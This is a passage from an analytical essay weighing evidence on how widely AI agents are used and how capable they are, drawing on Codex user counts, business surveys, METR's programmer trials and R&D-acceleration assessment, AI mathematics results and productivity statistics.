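Still, some of the findings would be hard to get wrong. The data come from logs of what people did, so they don't depend on memory as survey answers do. No plausible counting error could change the order of the three groups, because 0.7%, 17.3% and 97.9% are so far apart.

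The growth rate is less certain. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, from early 2026, put weekly Codex users at 1.6 million, more than triple the number at the start of the year. That implies at most about 530,000 users at the start of the year. With over 5 million by 2 June, the number grew more than ninefold. "More than fivefold" is consistent with this but is an odd way to describe it, so the study and the announcements may be counting different things.

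Some of the growth also came from wider access. During those months OpenAI launched Codex apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to free accounts. Other new users may have switched from a rival such as Claude Code. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) reports that early in the year Claude Code had more than four times as many weekly users as Codex. A programmer who moved from Claude Code to Codex would be a new user in OpenAI's data but wouldn't increase the number of people using agents.

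A large growth multiple is also hard to interpret without the starting number, because a small group can multiply many times and still be small. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of Codex users who weren't developers grew 137-fold among personal accounts and 189-fold among organisational ones. But they made up only a fifth of the 5 million Codex users OpenAI counted in June, or about a million people worldwide.

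Johnston and colleagues present agent use among OpenAI's staff as a view of what use may look like elsewhere once the obstacles to adoption are gone. The history of the company's legal and recruiting teams suggests some caution. In January 2026, Codex accounted for almost none of their AI use. Its share reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, while OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging every department to use it. Better tools contributed to the rise, but so did OpenAI's unusually strong enthusiasm for its own product. The rise does show that non-technical staff can switch to agents quickly, which the figures for programmers could not show.

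### Agent users beside chatbot users

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million users. 鲍, in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, compared this with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, a ratio of about 1.1%. By 30 September, according to IT之家, the agents had over 35 million users and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion, a ratio of about 2.9%. The July percentage is probably slightly too high, since ChatGPT had already reached 900 million in late February.

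The newest counts show how fast agents are spreading and how few people use them compared with chatbots. These counts can't simply be added together. CTV News reports that the billion active users OpenAI announced included people who used Codex and ChatGPT Work.

A product change can also move the count within days. Codex had 5 million weekly users in early June. According to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, the figure passed 8 million within a week of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July. But the 8 million included users of ChatGPT Work, which came out the same day. OpenAI had also moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, where many more people would see it, and reset everyone's usage limits. The better model may have been the main reason for the increase, but the count can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

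The only estimate for Claude Code is indirect. 虎嗅网 reports that Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, less than a quarter of Claude Code's total, which would mean Claude Code had more than 2.4 million. The estimate relies on this one trade publication and is nearly a year old.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is more informative about spending. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 customers spent more than $100,000, while people who used Claude Enterprise for work other than coding averaged less than $75 a month. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which is more than those people spent, on average, in 32 months. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI's staff don't pay those prices, but such a wide gap suggests that few office workers outside the AI companies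 keep agents running all day.

Spending can also understate growth in use. According to the filing, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer whose bill stayed the same could have run two-thirds more tasks.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

The best figures for American firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. Because the question covers any kind of AI, these figures are an upper limit on the share of firms that knowingly use agents.

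Other US surveys give much higher numbers. Allen compares the Census Bureau's 18% for the end of 2025 with 78% from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. The 78% is the share of the labour force employed by firms that use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If 15% of smaller firms and 60% of these large ones used AI, about 15% of all firms would use it, but about 40% of employees would work for a firm that did.

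Allen considers differences in samples and units the most likely explanation for the gap, but they probably explain less of it than one would expect. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed an extra set of AI questions in the Census survey and found that weighting the answers by employment raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. That still leaves 46 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives'. Allen's other explanations may account for much of the rest. People answering the Census survey may think that only substantial use counts, and senior executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

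The wording of a survey question can by itself change the result a great deal. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in any business function, and the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, from about 5% to about 12%. Treating the old and new answers as one series would make this look like a sudden jump in manufacturers' use of AI.

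Official surveys have weaknesses too, and only about 10% of firms answered the Census Bureau's extra questions. If AI users were twice as likely to answer as other firms, the true rate behind an 18% result would be about 10%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 31%. But about 117,000 firms did answer, and the Census Bureau has no commercial interest in the result.

#### Surveys that ask about agents

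Most of the widely quoted figures on agent use come from consulting and research firms, and readers often see them in lists of statistics that leave out the survey question. Enterprise DNA lists results from Gartner and KPMG, Digital Applied (2026) lists results from McKinsey, and *42% of Businesses Now Run AI Agents in Production* (Bowling, 2026) quotes KPMG and PwC.

| Share of organisations | What it counts | Original survey |
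|---|---|---|
| 17% | Have deployed agents | Gartner |
| 23% | Are scaling agents somewhere in the business | McKinsey, November 2025 |
| 42% | Have at least some agents in production | KPMG |
| 56% | Report that employees have adopted agents | KPMG, second quarter of 2026 |
| 62% | Are scaling agents or experimenting with them | McKinsey, November 2025 |
| 79% | Are adopting agents "in some form" | PwC |

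In one McKinsey survey, 23% of organisations were scaling agents and another 39% were experimenting with them. A writer can therefore report adoption as low as 23% or as high as 62% from the same answers.

Survey results depend on who is asked as much as on how the question is worded. Gartner's 17% for agents matches the bottom of the Census range for AI of any kind. If both described the same firms, nearly every American business with AI would have deployed agents, so Gartner probably surveyed larger or more technical organisations. KPMG's 56% comes from a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and was up from 23% a quarter earlier. Agents were spreading quickly, but such a large jump may partly reflect changes in who answered or how they understood the question. KPMG's 42%, which Bowling quoted in March, is hard to reconcile with that rise and presumably comes from a different survey.

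The British government's *AI Adoption Research*, published by DSIT, asked firms directly about agents. It used 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025, mostly with firms that had at least five employees. Of the firms surveyed, 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, which is about 1% of all firms. Codex first came out around then, so the figure is a baseline for comparison rather than an estimate of current use. Asking the same question now would show how much use has changed.

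A sponsor's interests and contacts can also affect a survey's results. *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that a March 2026 survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and Atos, an IT services company, found that 54% of UK firms used AI. About 94% of the respondents were small or medium-sized. Three months later the ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, and only 49% even among those with at least 250. Firms that answer a chamber of commerce's questions about AI may be more interested in it than other firms.

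The ONS also measures how deeply firms use AI. Between late 2023 and June 2026, the share of firms using AI nearly tripled from 12%, while the average number of AI technologies each used rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. This average is a weak measure of agent use, because a firm that goes from asking a chatbot occasional questions to running fifty agents still uses one technology, a large language model. A newer question, about how extensively firms use AI, is a better measure. Only 10% of the firms that used AI said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms with ten or more employees.

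### Old software with a new name

Software companies have a reason to call their existing products agents, a practice known as "agent washing". The word was also already used for older products, such as the "virtual agents" that the Census Bureau's original question gave as an example of AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux et al.) lists virtual agents among the common uses of AI. Many of them answered customers from a script, so they were fixed workflows rather than agents.

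Measured adoption can rise without any firm installing new software if suppliers rename existing products "agents". For example, if ten of 100 firms use real agents and another 30 have an automated help desk, renaming half of the help desks would raise a survey's count from ten to 25. Surveys could reduce this error by asking what the software does, such as whether it chose and carried out several steps in the firm's systems without a person or a script fixing the order.

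| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Breadth among one company's customers | Includes people who only chat or try it once; jumps when apps merge |
| Growth multiple | Speed of spread | Looks enormous from a tiny start |
| Share of firms using agents | Breadth among employers | Counts one trial like full use; includes renamed software |
| Longest task delegated | Ambition of users | Rises when people make more requests; the task may fail |
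| Agents running at once | Depth among heavy users | Counts agents that are stuck or waiting |
| Spending | Depth, and willingness to pay | Can stay flat as prices fall and use grows |
| Share of text generated | How far AI use has moved from chatbots to agents | Agents produce more text per job; a few users dominate |

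## Looking for results that capable agents would produce

People can use agents heavily and get little from them. But if agents do substantial work unaided, programmers should finish jobs sooner, AI companies should improve their models faster, researchers should solve problems they couldn't solve before, and eventually the economy should produce more per hour of work. These results are harder to inflate than user counts. Each could have other causes, though, so evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without agents.

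Accelerating revenue can be misleading evidence of better agents. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Better agents could explain that acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up anyway as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

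### Randomised trials with programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides when people may use AI, so other causes should affect both sides of the comparison equally. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as bug reports and feature requests, on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was the change in completion time:

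$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Jobs took 19% longer with AI. Becker and colleagues had expected $S$ to be negative, as had nearly everyone they asked. Economists had predicted that AI would cut completion times by 39%, machine-learning experts said 38%, and the programmers said 24%.

The programmers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80.

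The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the effect might have been tiny. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the programmers knew them intimately, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and the tools they studied are now far out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because many newer estimates come from asking people how much AI helps them.

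In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

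#### How selection distorts the trials

The second trial ran into trouble because programmers had come to rely on agents. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

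Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the programmer holds back from the trial four of the five jobs where AI helps, the six that remain take 60 hours without AI and 55 with it. The trial then shows a saving of only 8%, no matter how carefully the researchers randomize. As agents improve, people will hold back more of these jobs, and the trial could miss most of the progress.

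METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. And some participants didn't finish jobs on which they couldn't use AI. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the jobs completed without AI were unusually quick, which would again make AI look less useful.

Using several agents at once also makes the time spent on a job ambiguous. If a programmer starts three agents on three-hour jobs and all finish in three hours, the programmer might record three hours for each. The trial would find no speed-up, although output had tripled.

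METR has considered assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from choosing which jobs to submit, but even more of them would refuse to join. METR could also set the jobs itself, which would make the comparison cleaner but the jobs less like ordinary work. Paying more for a shorter trial seems the most promising of its ideas, since people may be more willing to give up agents for a week than for several months.

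### Self-reports and lines of code

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's judgment of their own productivity. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the survey figures may well be too high.

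Anthropic's staff report larger gains. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 the median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings, which is one strict reading of the claim. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

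Output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic concedes that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Kwa (2026) argues in a personal note that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

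One simple version of such a model multiplies code by everything else that goes into research:

$$\text{output} = (\text{code})^{s} \times (\text{other work})^{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the importance of code. If each line is as useful as before, eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold when $s$ is one half and 2-fold when $s$ is one third. If each line is now half as useful, the gains fall to 2-fold and 1.6-fold. Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which can't be checked by counting lines.

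Epoch AI tries to correct for padded code in OpenAI's public Codex repository by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, individual contributors submitted more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. Nobody could do that much by hand in one day, but a contributor could submit several days' work at once. The growth in that share is more informative than any single day, provided contributors haven't started submitting larger batches and the AI estimates are sound.

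### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so any large effect of agents should show up early in how fast these companies improve their models. METR examined this in its November assessment and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

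The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. These unreleased models make it hard to argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Still, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is about a third smaller than METR's main estimate.

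The published interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the team settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

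In a public report in August, Anthropic gave a lower estimate, saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Companies that sell AI usually have an interest in exaggerating its effects, but one whose safety policy sets a threshold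 at a doubling also has a reason to understate them.

#### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October, partly because it had ruled out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute. Interviews also gave a plausible explanation of how AI could have helped. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mostly to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full report.

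The best rival explanation is a change in how Anthropic trains its models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread that began in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited agents with that acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit a year later.

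Data from Epoch AI make this plausible. On three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several things changed at once, including how much computing power models used to answer questions, so the data can't isolate the cause. METR, which saw internal figures on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, may have had good grounds for rejecting this explanation, but outsiders can't check them.

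If agents caused the speedup, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its agents improve, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time, since its agents are about as good. If a new training method caused it, progress at both companies should settle at a steady rate. So far, nostalgebraist sees the rate of progress double only once at each company, which favours the training explanation. But with so few models, a recent second acceleration would be easy to miss.

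Anthropic has no natural control group, because no otherwise identical company works without AI. Rival companies are a poor substitute because they use agents too, so comparing them with Anthropic could hide an effect they all share. Anthropic could instead give each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest, then compare how quickly the two halves reached goals set in advance. Teams share code and ideas, so this would probably understate the benefit, but it would still give outsiders a measured estimate.

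#### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because part of a model's improvement comes from extra training compute, which was growing anyway. Suppose a third of the earlier progress came from compute and two thirds came from better methods. For total progress to double while compute grows as before, methods must contribute five thirds instead of two thirds, or 2.5 times as much. If half of the earlier progress had come from compute, the factor would be 3.

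Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate at which researchers improve methods takes nine times the labour. If methods improve two to three times as fast, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten after allowing for the easiest ideas running out.

Because of the squaring, this result is very sensitive to the estimate of how much AI raised the overall pace. If AI had raised it by 1.4 times instead of 2, the same steps would give a labour speed-up of only 2.6 to 3.2, before the last adjustment. Cotra notes that the figure of ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. But the staff figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The headcount that OpenAI's researchers would trade for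 the best agents implies a much smaller gain, equivalent to about two thirds more staff, and adding staff usually helps less than speeding up the existing staff by the same proportion.

The acceleration METR found is stronger evidence that agents are capable than that they can work alone. People who direct agents closely and run many more experiments could produce the same acceleration. Chan and Huamani also quote METR's judgment that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that it soon might.

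Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress does keep accelerating, the case for crediting agents will be stronger, because a one-off change in training wouldn't cause continued acceleration.

### Mathematical discoveries

The mathematics results of 2026 are much easier to attribute to AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. No plausible change in hiring or funding could have made human mathematicians so much more productive so suddenly.

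The best-known result is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for a combined total of about 880,000 hours, or 100 years.

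A search that makes thousands of attempts can succeed even if the agents usually fail. If each independent attempt has one chance in 10,000 of success, then 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A proof checker can find that success among thousands of failures with little effort, but tasks that depend on judgment have no equivalent check. A proof found this way is therefore weak evidence that a single agent would do a typical job reliably.

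But the agents must also have been good enough for 10,000 attempts to have a realistic chance of finding the solution. If each attempt had one chance in a billion, a search of that size would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) made a similar point about another result that AI found. The counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. AI is also good at more than finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

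The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of autonomy if people supplied its central idea. The agents would still have carried out a very long and difficult argument, but they would have exercised less of the judgment that research requires. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. It is better evidence of a powerful collaboration between people and AI than of agents working alone.

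These results should greatly increase confidence that AI can do extremely hard work when a program or an expert can check the answer. They should have much less effect on confidence in claim 2, which covers office work in several occupations, because an AI that was brilliant at mathematics and poor at accounts or design could have produced all of them. Famous problems are also an unusual sample, since AI companies have an obvious reason to spend heavily on them. A similar jump in a field without a quick way to check answers, such as history or corporate strategy, would be stronger evidence of generality, but informed people would take much longer to recognise it.

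### National output and employment

Productivity statistics cover the whole economy, so they could in principle capture useful work of every kind. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so it shows no sign of a surge.

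We wouldn't expect agents to have visibly raised national productivity yet. Even if they let 3% of workers produce 30% more, national output per hour would rise by only 0.9%. Spread over two years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide.

The effect also takes time. A firm has to try an agent, connect it to existing systems, learn which jobs it does well and change people's duties. Output per hour may even fall during that period, because staff spend time on the new system before it saves them any. Some benefits never appear properly in the statistics. A proof of a famous conjecture adds almost nothing to measured output, and the same is true of a better report that a firm sells at the old price.

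A rise in economic output would be hard to interpret as a sign of capable agents, because building AI raises output before the AI does any work. A new data centre counts towards national output even if the agents running in it are useless. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) attributed an upward revision in growth partly to business investment driven by the AI build-out.

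Employees' share of national income has fallen, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026), pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But large profits at companies that make chips or own data centres would also reduce the share, even if agents had replaced no workers.

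Capable agents could push employment up or down. If agents let a firm write software with half the staff, it might dismiss the other half, or it might cut its prices and win enough new business to keep them. A fall in programming jobs could also come from high interest rates or earlier overhiring. Evaluators would learn more by comparing employment in one occupation across similar firms, some of which adopted agents a year before the others. Growing firms may adopt agents sooner, so evaluators would also need to check that the two groups were hiring at the same rate before either adopted them.

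A much larger change would be hard to explain without agents. If computer work took up 40% of all working hours and agents took over a quarter of it, they would save a tenth of all hours. Once the freed workers were producing as much elsewhere, output per hour would be about 11% higher. Spread over five years, that would add 2.1 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, doubling its present rate.

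## Deciding what mass public deployment shows

National statistics are slow to reflect new technology, but a company can release an agent to a huge audience in a day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes new agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, on a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. Mass public deployment means a release to the general public followed by use by millions of people. Some people regard it as the best proof that agents are capable, while others think it mainly proves that AI companies are good at selling their products.

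The two sides mostly disagree about the likelihood ratio, and in particular about how often weak agents would reach millions of users.

### The case for strong evidence

The argument has four premises:

1. Real work is messier than tests, so an agent that copes with it must be more capable than one that only scores well.
2. Paying users stop using what fails.
3. When many different people use an agent, they reveal how wide its range is.
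4. Companies have every reason to release agents that work, so if nobody released any, that would suggest that nobody had any.

Real work is messier than a benchmark. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions in which people used agents in varied ways, corrected them substantially and often worked in ways quite unlike a benchmark. An agent that needed perfect instructions would soon disappoint these users. But the corrections mean that user and agent produced the finished work together, so knowing that millions of jobs got done doesn't show how much the agent contributed.

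Unlike testers, paying users know whether an agent's work was useful to them. An accountant who has to redo an agent's reconciliations every month will eventually stop asking for them. But even an agent that usually fails can be worth keeping. In the earlier example of an eight-hour job that takes an hour to check, delegating saves time at any success rate above 12.5%. Continued use therefore shows that an agent is worth using, which is a much lower standard than the 80% reliability in claim 2 (that agents can do a day's office work). Unattended use is far more informative, because only people who have stopped checking need a highly reliable agent. Even those people may be mistaken, like the programmers in METR's trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

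Millions of users will also try an agent on more kinds of work than any test contains. Johnston and colleagues cite research on a browser agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, whose early users gave it tasks in shopping, travel, learning, media and careers as well as office work. These are only tasks people attempted, though, and most of the results may have disappointed them. Repeated use for the same kind of work would be more convincing. In June 2026, more than a year after Codex came out, its users outside OpenAI were still mostly developers, whereas OpenAI's own staff also used it for recruiting, sales and planning.

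The premise about companies' incentives has support from inside the industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Ten mentioned financial pressure as a reason for companies to release even models that could speed up AI research. One, a start-up founder, said the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue, so holding a model back is expensive. Because a company with a good agent will probably sell it, the absence of good agents from the market is some evidence that no company has one. A release is weaker evidence that an agent is good, since a company may well sell a mediocre one too.

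### Hype, subsidies and supervision

Some launches have little to do with how well an agent works. In February 2026 AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a vague Super Bowl advertisement and promised an agent that anyone could use. Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a username, and suspected there was no product.

Hype is a poor explanation for lasting use, because curiosity fades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the early figure mostly counted people who will try any app that gets enough attention. A user count taken six months after a launch is therefore much better evidence than one taken after two weeks.

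Subsidies can sustain use after curiosity fades. The Next Web reports that Sam Altman repeatedly reset the usage caps on OpenAI's agents to encourage adoption, so customers got some of their use at no extra charge. But using a free agent still takes time. Someone who spends 20 minutes briefing an agent and another 20 discovering that its work is useless has lost 40 minutes. Subsidised use is weakest as evidence of usefulness when jobs run automatically, because nobody spends time on them and worthless results may go unnoticed.

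Much of the general public's use is shallow, as critics also point out, but this is less true of people who have adopted agents. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 80.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour.

Heavy use may still involve constant supervision. Axios reported in June that a growing number of power users felt "mentally fried" from trying to keep track of several agents at once. That is evidence against the agents' autonomy, but not against their ability. A person who watches five agents all day can give each about 12 minutes of attention an hour, and an agent that does useful work with so little attention must be fairly capable, even though it still needs those 12 minutes.

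### AI as "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor have also developed the best-known account of why use might lag far behind ability. By "normal technology" they mean that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but slowly. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their work, divides the process into four stages:

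1. Researchers invent a method or ability, such as the language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn what the products are good for, for instance by making simple apps.
4. People and institutions adapt, which may require new jobs, procedures or laws.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of the delay is widely known.

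Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but those people may take years to use it well. Their most striking example is OpenAI's reasoning (or "thinking") models, which fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used on any given day almost a year after release. Then OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users could already choose such models before then, so a lack of AI ability can't explain most of the earlier low use.

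Agents face further obstacles inside companies. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, describes a "trust tax", which is the need to log every action an agent takes and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester thinks this still costs too much. Even Bank of New York, which it considers about as advanced as any regulated company, hasn't got the full benefit of its agents. Johnston and colleagues add that a firm needs to give agents access to its files and systems, and needs staff who can review the agents' work.

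Faster work doesn't always produce more of what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law and science, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use agents to write twice as many arguments, the lawyers produce more but the case doesn't end any sooner.

If this account is right, low use is weak evidence against capable agents, because use would be low for years either way. Narayanan and Kapoor regard ability as necessary but not always sufficient for transformative effects. Large effects would therefore be strong evidence of ability, even though a lack of them would prove little. Deep, unattended use would also be stronger evidence of ability on this account, because a firm will rewrite its procedures and accept the liability only if an agent is worth a lot to it.

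Agents may overcome some of these obstacles themselves. For example, a firm doesn't need to rebuild its systems for an agent that can operate ordinary desktop software. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams moved most of their AI use to Codex within a few months, though they had far more encouragement than staff elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in September 2025 before most of the growth in agents, concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. But making agents more capable won't by itself settle who is liable when one sends a client the wrong figures.

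### Models that stay inside the company

Companies may also have more capable systems than the ones they release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. A company that automated some of these researchers' work could pull further ahead of its rivals, and might then cut back its public releases to protect its lead.

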